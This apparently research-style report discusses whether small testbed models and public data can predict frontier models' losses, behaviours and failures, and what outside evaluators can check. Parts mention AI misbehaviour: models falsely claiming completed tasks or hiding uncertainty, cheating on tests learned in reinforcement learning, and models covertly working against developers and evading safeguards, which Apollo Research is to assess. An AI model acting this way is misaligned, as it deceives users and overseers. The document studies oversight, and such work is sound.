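A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than the naive guess scores 0. Zhao and colleagues take the geometric mean of the error ratios across runs.

| Forecaster | Skill on loss curves | Skill on rewards in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Best curve fitter | 0.62 | 0.13 |

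The curve fitter uses no information about the experiment but predicted loss curves nearly as well as the best language model, so the beginning of a smooth curve evidently contains most of the information needed to predict the rest. Rewards are noisier, and the language models predicted them better when given the description and code. All methods did much worse on sparsely logged runs from the public, where Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

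The forecasters saw part of the run itself, so these scores are the right comparison for forecasts made after a run has started, and are not directly comparable with Delphi's result. Adding the histories of related runs to the prompt cut the error on loss curves by 39 percent, so other runs can help even a forecaster who has seen the start of the run in question.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a sweep in which a change to the code took effect only after the observed part of each run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in it. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20 percent mark was right for 46 percent of pairs. The perfect score may not generalize because the pairs came from a single sweep, but it suggests using such predictions as a baseline for the intervention test too. A testbed that correctly ranks two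 changes may add no new information if a well-informed reader could already guess which one would help.

### Forecasts of mechanisms and behaviour

No one appears to have publicly used small models to register a forecast of a larger model's internal mechanism, its response to steering or a behaviour that matters for safety. The nearest example is Wen and colleagues' forecast for Muon and AdamW at 7 billion parameters, which predicts an intervention's effect on loss rather than on any of these.

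A correct forecast of loss is weak evidence on these other matters because loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a behaviour such as deceiving the user affects one token in 100,000, and the large model's loss on those tokens differs by 5 from the value predicted from the small models. This drastic difference in behaviour changes the average loss by only 0.00005. A forecast error of 0.2 percent on a loss of 2.25 is 90 times as large. Many behaviours that worry people also arise in fine-tuning, after the training run whose loss was forecast has ended.

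A successful forecast also supports the fitted curve and the recipe's scaling rules rather than any particular small model. Delphi's 6.7-billion-parameter model was one point in a grid, and nobody expected its loss to match that of the 25-billion-parameter model. As with any shared scaling curve, an accurate forecast is no evidence that the two models share circuits.

Forecasts of behaviour could take much less compute to test than forecasts of loss, because a forecast about an intervention on a finished model has to be recorded before the intervention but not before pretraining. For example, a researcher could give all the Delphi models the same basic chat training, then fine-tune one copy of each small model on bad medical advice and another on harmless text. The effect at each size is the difference in how often the two copies give misaligned answers. The researcher would fit a rule to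 these effects and publish the expected effect for the 25-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning it. The naive forecast would be the effect measured in the largest of the small models. The variation between the extra seeds at the larger budgets would indicate how closely a forecast should be expected to match the result.

Nobody has a formula that predicts such effects as well as the scaling law predicts loss, so early forecasts would probably often be wrong. If researchers registered every attempt, the wrong forecasts would still be useful because they would show the failure rate, which published retests cannot.

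## What can be checked when the frontier model's weights and data are closed

Anyone could run the fine-tuning experiment suggested for the Delphi models, because Marin publishes their weights. Developers of closed frontier models sell access to a model but keep its weights and training data private, and often its size too. Which of the four tests an outsider can run on such a model depends on how much the developer lets them see and change.

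### Six levels of access

The access levels below range from what any customer can do to what an employee can do. Each row assumes that the researcher fully controls the testbed, so the only limits are on access to the target.

| Access to the target | Scaling-curve test | Mechanism test | Intervention test | Prediction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs only | No | No | Changes to the prompt | Forecasts of scores and behaviour |
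| Token probabilities | Loss on chosen text, but no curve | No | Changes to the prompt, measured more finely | Also forecasts of loss on chosen text |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | No | No | Also fine-tuning on data the developer accepts | Also forecasts of the effects of fine-tuning |
| Open weights | Only with several sizes from one recipe and their token counts | Yes | Also steering and unrestricted fine-tuning | Also forecasts of mechanisms and of responses to steering |
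| Open weights, data and checkpoints | Yes | Yes, throughout training | Also changes to the recipe, at sizes the researcher can afford | Also forecasts of pretraining loss, if made before the run ends |
| Work inside the laboratory | Yes | Yes | All of these, but rarely a second full-size run | All of these |

A researcher who sees only a frontier model's text can still run a weak form of the intervention test. They could add a mistaken opinion to the start of each question and measure how much more often each model agrees with it. They could also use small models to forecast how often an upcoming frontier model will agree with such opinions, publish the forecast, and check it on the day of release.

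With token probabilities, a researcher can detect changes too small to alter the model's answer. If the interface also returns probabilities for text the researcher supplies, they can calculate the model's loss on that text. But they can't place that loss on a scaling curve without knowing the model's size and how much data it was trained on.

Fine-tuning through an interface allows the strongest test of a fully closed model. Without seeing any weights, a researcher could run the experiment suggested for Delphi on both the testbed and the target, fine-tuning each on bad medical advice and, as a control, on harmless text. However, the developer may refuse harmful training data. It may also set the learning rate without disclosing it, in which case the researcher can't use the same rate on the testbed.

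### Published losses without sizes

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses for its closed models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported them as log-perplexity, another name for average next-token error. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8.

Using these figures in a scaling-curve test would require model sizes and token counts, which Pachocki didn't give. The models also don't form a family, since OpenAI changed its methods over the years. The test text is OpenAI's own code, so an outsider can't score a small open model on it without the company's help.

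The unit of measurement, loss per token, may also have changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a concern that the figures don't correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If a model's total loss on a passage is 900, its loss per token is 0.90 with a tokenizer that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, but equally good predictions give 1.00 with one that splits it into 900.

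Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that nobody knows the irreducible loss of this text. He also writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. So even a small model that predicted these losses perfectly would not have predicted the large models' abilities.

### Open models as stand-ins

A researcher who can't examine a closed model can study a large open one and assume the two are alike. This replaces the inference from small models to large ones with an inference from open models to closed ones, which may be just as uncertain. An open model of the same size can still differ in its training data and post-training. It also can't be used to study abilities that only the closed model has.

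Few developers disclose the training data of their large models. Pythia, OLMo and Marin are exceptions, and the largest model among them is Marin's, with 535 billion parameters. König and colleagues note that the pretraining data mix is missing for many other models with open weights. Researchers can look for circuits in such a model and steer it, but they can't reproduce its training recipe at a smaller scale.

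Developers of closed models disclose even less. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of Claude 4's training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, data from third parties and paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and text that Anthropic generated itself. Someone who wanted to train a small model on a similar mix would not know how much of each source to use and could not obtain several of the sources.

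Laboratories also publish studies of their own models' internal workings. If a laboratory reports a circuit in a closed model, outsiders can look for the same circuit in an open one. But they can't repeat the original analysis or vary its settings, and Mahale's thousands of analyses of GPT-2 small showed how much the settings matter. If outsiders don't find the circuit, they can't tell whether the models or the methods differ.

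### Comparing many public models

Some researchers look for patterns across models that others have released, without training their own. They treat each model as one observation, with the known parts of its training recipe as possible causes and its scores as outcomes. Unlike experiments on proxy models, these observational studies can include models as large as the target frontier model. But nobody assigned the recipes at random, so a recipe associated with high scores may not have caused them.

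König and colleagues single out the release date as a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but there is evidence that developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to resemble benchmark tasks.

Suppose models from 2023 with an old architecture average 50 on a test, and models from 2026 with a new architecture average 65. The new architecture might add 3 points and the newer data 12, or the other way round. If every model with the new architecture also has newer data, we can't tell from the scores which is true, however many models there are.

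The usual remedy is to compare models trained on similar data, but that requires knowing what the data were. Researchers often use a measurable substitute, such as a model's loss on legal text instead of the share of legal text in its training data, but the two may not measure the same thing. There are also too few well-documented models to account for everything that varies between them, since a data mixture alone can have thousands of components.

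König and colleagues describe a partial solution from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who fine-tuned all the models in their sample on data relevant to the test. This gave older models some of the preparation that newer ones may already have had. The results suggested that such preparation explains an important part of the apparent gain in efficiency. But fine-tuning also changed what the test measured, from how well pretraining had taught a skill to how readily a model adapts to a test.

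The same confounding affects comparisons between an old testbed and a new target. If Pythia and a current closed model respond differently to a prompt, the cause could be size or several years of changes in data and fine-tuning. Pooling many model families gives a more precise estimate of the average effect, but if the effect differs between families, that average may be wrong for the target.

### OpenAI's check of a public dataset against private conversations

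A developer can compare a public substitute with private evidence that outsiders never see. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* to find out whether outsiders could estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use. They tested the frontier models themselves, and their substitute was a set of conversations rather than a small model. The conversations came from WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people had agreed to share in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

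Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these conversations and had each of five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply. A judge model checked every reply for 19 kinds of failure, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have completed a task. Sheahan and Carroll compared the failure rates with estimates from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

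The real rates differed by up to four orders of magnitude. The predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95 percent were within a factor of 11. If the failure rate predicted from WildChat is 1 in 1,000, the real rate could easily be anywhere from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 91. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to detect whether a new model has doubled the rate of a particular failure.

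Part of the error comes from the method rather than the age of the conversations. OpenAI's predictions still had errors when it applied the same method to its own recent conversations, and the errors with WildChat were only 1.86 times as large. The WildChat predictions also gave some indication of which models had the highest rates of a given failure, with an average rank correlation of 0.57 between predicted and real rates.

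Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the analysis with the reasoning hidden from the judge. The average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts from the user, roughly tripled.

Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure as for the rest. These six mostly concern agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out long tasks. WildChat contains little of this kind of work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user. The predictions were still accurate for one of the six in GPT-5.1, the model known for it. GPT-5.1 had learned to call a search tool as if it were a calculator, and it did so about as often on WildChat as in real use.

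Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four laboratories on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Their ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, on the 11 models that appeared in both. They point out that both methods may mainly measure how good a model is in general. They also worried that their OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models, so they tried a second judge and got nearly the same ranking. This doesn't rule out a shared bias, because the second judge was also an OpenAI model.

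### What outsiders have to take on trust

A developer could validate a small testbed in the same way, by making the same intervention on the testbed and on its closed model, then publishing how much the effects differed. Outsiders would learn how large the errors usually are and could allow for them when they used the testbed for a similar question. The developer should do this for each kind of question, because in the WildChat study, an outsider who applied the average error for ordinary chat to agents would have been far too confident.

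Only the developer can do this, since only the developer has the right answers. In the WildChat study, readers have to trust OpenAI's choice of real conversations, the judge's verdicts on them and the resulting rates. OpenAI also measured both sets of rates on its full deployed system, including the safety measures around the model, and an outsider may not be able to reproduce that system. Since the five models were already in use, this was a held-out test and not a registered prediction. An evaluator with access to the private conversations could recalculate the rates without releasing any conversations, and readers would then have to take much less on trust.

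### The proposal to release small analogs

In October 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues proposed legally requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it as a testbed within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent of the frontier model's parameters, a similar architecture, and the same training data and objectives. The developer would finish its training by distillation from the large model. Outsiders would get the weights under a permissive licence, training scripts or similar documentation, and a general description of the data.

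The best argument for the proposal is that only the developer can build such a testbed. Any small model that outsiders train will differ from a closed target in data as well as size, and an analog would remove most of the difference in data. Researchers anywhere could study the analog without signing a confidentiality agreement, while the developer kept its large model private. Upadhyay and colleagues add that developers have too little reason to release an analog voluntarily, because most of the benefit would go to others.

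The proposal cites Meta's Llama models as a precedent and counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used them. But Meta did not release Llama as a small copy of a closed model, so the count shows only that researchers will use an open model, not that their results hold for a closed one. The proposal's evidence on steering vectors also comes only from fairly small open models.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, or about 0.1 percent of the cost of training a frontier model. This seems too low given their own requirements, because a model with 0.5 to 5 percent of the parameters, trained on the same text, needs 0.5 to 5 percent of the compute, which is 5 to 50 times the share they estimate. They argue that the analog can share the large model's data preparation and software, but this doesn't reduce the computation needed for training.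 A developer could still afford the analog, but if the developer trained it on less text to save money, it would no longer share the target's recipe.

Another objection is that distillation could leak the large model's abilities to competitors or to people who would misuse them. The proposal's safeguards are the size cap, the delay and a security check before release. But the proposal also cites research in which distilled models lost less than 2 percent of their capability, as evidence that analogs would represent large models well. Analogs that capable can't also be assumed to be too weak to help competitors or be misused. The conflict is unavoidable for dangerous abilities, because researchers can't study an ability in an analog that lacks it.

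An analog made by distillation may also be unfaithful. A frontier model might learn to cheat on tests through reinforcement learning, whereas its analog would learn by copying. Szablewski and colleagues found that copying can make a quirk harder to identify in distilled students, so an analog could behave like its target but mislead researchers about how easy the behaviour is to detect.

Outsiders could not easily check the match either. The proposal lets developers keep their optimizers and the details of their data secret, and it sets a wide size range partly to hide how large the frontier model is. An analog with 10 billion parameters could correspond to a frontier model with anywhere from 200 billion to 2 trillion, so outsiders could not place the two on one scaling curve.

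Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models, and they call for continued validation. But their list of what a developer must release includes no measurements on the large model. A regulator could require the developer to apply a fixed set of interventions to both the small and large models and publish the effects. Without such results, users of the mandated testbed would have to assume that it is faithful to the large model.

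### What embedded evaluators may inspect

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Four developers, including these two, had already given the nonprofit METR more access than customers get. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

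Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly.

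OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November. The table draws on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of checkpoints and of the model's work in training and tests; monitoring records |
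| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, some staff |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some staff |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training runs | "Deep access", not defined further |

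Critics say this falls well short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

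Even an evaluator with broad access may not be able to publish the information a study of testbeds would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors. Model sizes, data mixtures and losses could well be redacted for the same reason. Readers would then have METR's word as well as Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still couldn't check the result.

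Laws may widen access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require the largest developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time, but doesn't define "adequate".

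### Paired experiments inside a laboratory

As described, none of OpenAI's four assignments is meant to compare small models with large ones. METR's first phase concerns a single large run, and Apollo Research will assess four claims about whether models subvert oversight. METR has broader access at Anthropic, which might allow a paired experiment, although comparing circuits would be difficult without knowing the architecture.

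A paired experiment on finished models would be a modest addition to this work. The evaluators would need a small model trained by the target's recipe, permission to fine-tune or steer both models, and the right to publish the two effects. For example, they could report that the same fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers by 12 percentage points in the small model and 9 in the large one, without revealing the size or data of either. The result would be more credible if they registered a forecast first, as Marin did for its losses.

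Testing a change to the training recipe would normally require a second frontier run, but a developer could answer some questions about data within a single run. König and colleagues describe experiments that apply the treatment to individual documents instead of whole models. For example, a developer could write 2,000 fictional documents, add the same random half of them to the training data of a small and a large model, and compare each model's loss on the two halves. The gap would measure how much each model retains from a document it trained on.

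This works only for effects that differ from one document to another. It can't show whether mathematical texts improve reasoning, because a run produces only one model to test. Training on one document can also change the loss on others, since they all alter the same weights. In some earlier experiments, inserting data lowered the model's accuracy by up to 5 percent, although other kinds of insertion had a negligible effect. The evaluators would therefore have to agree on the design with the developer before the frontier run began.
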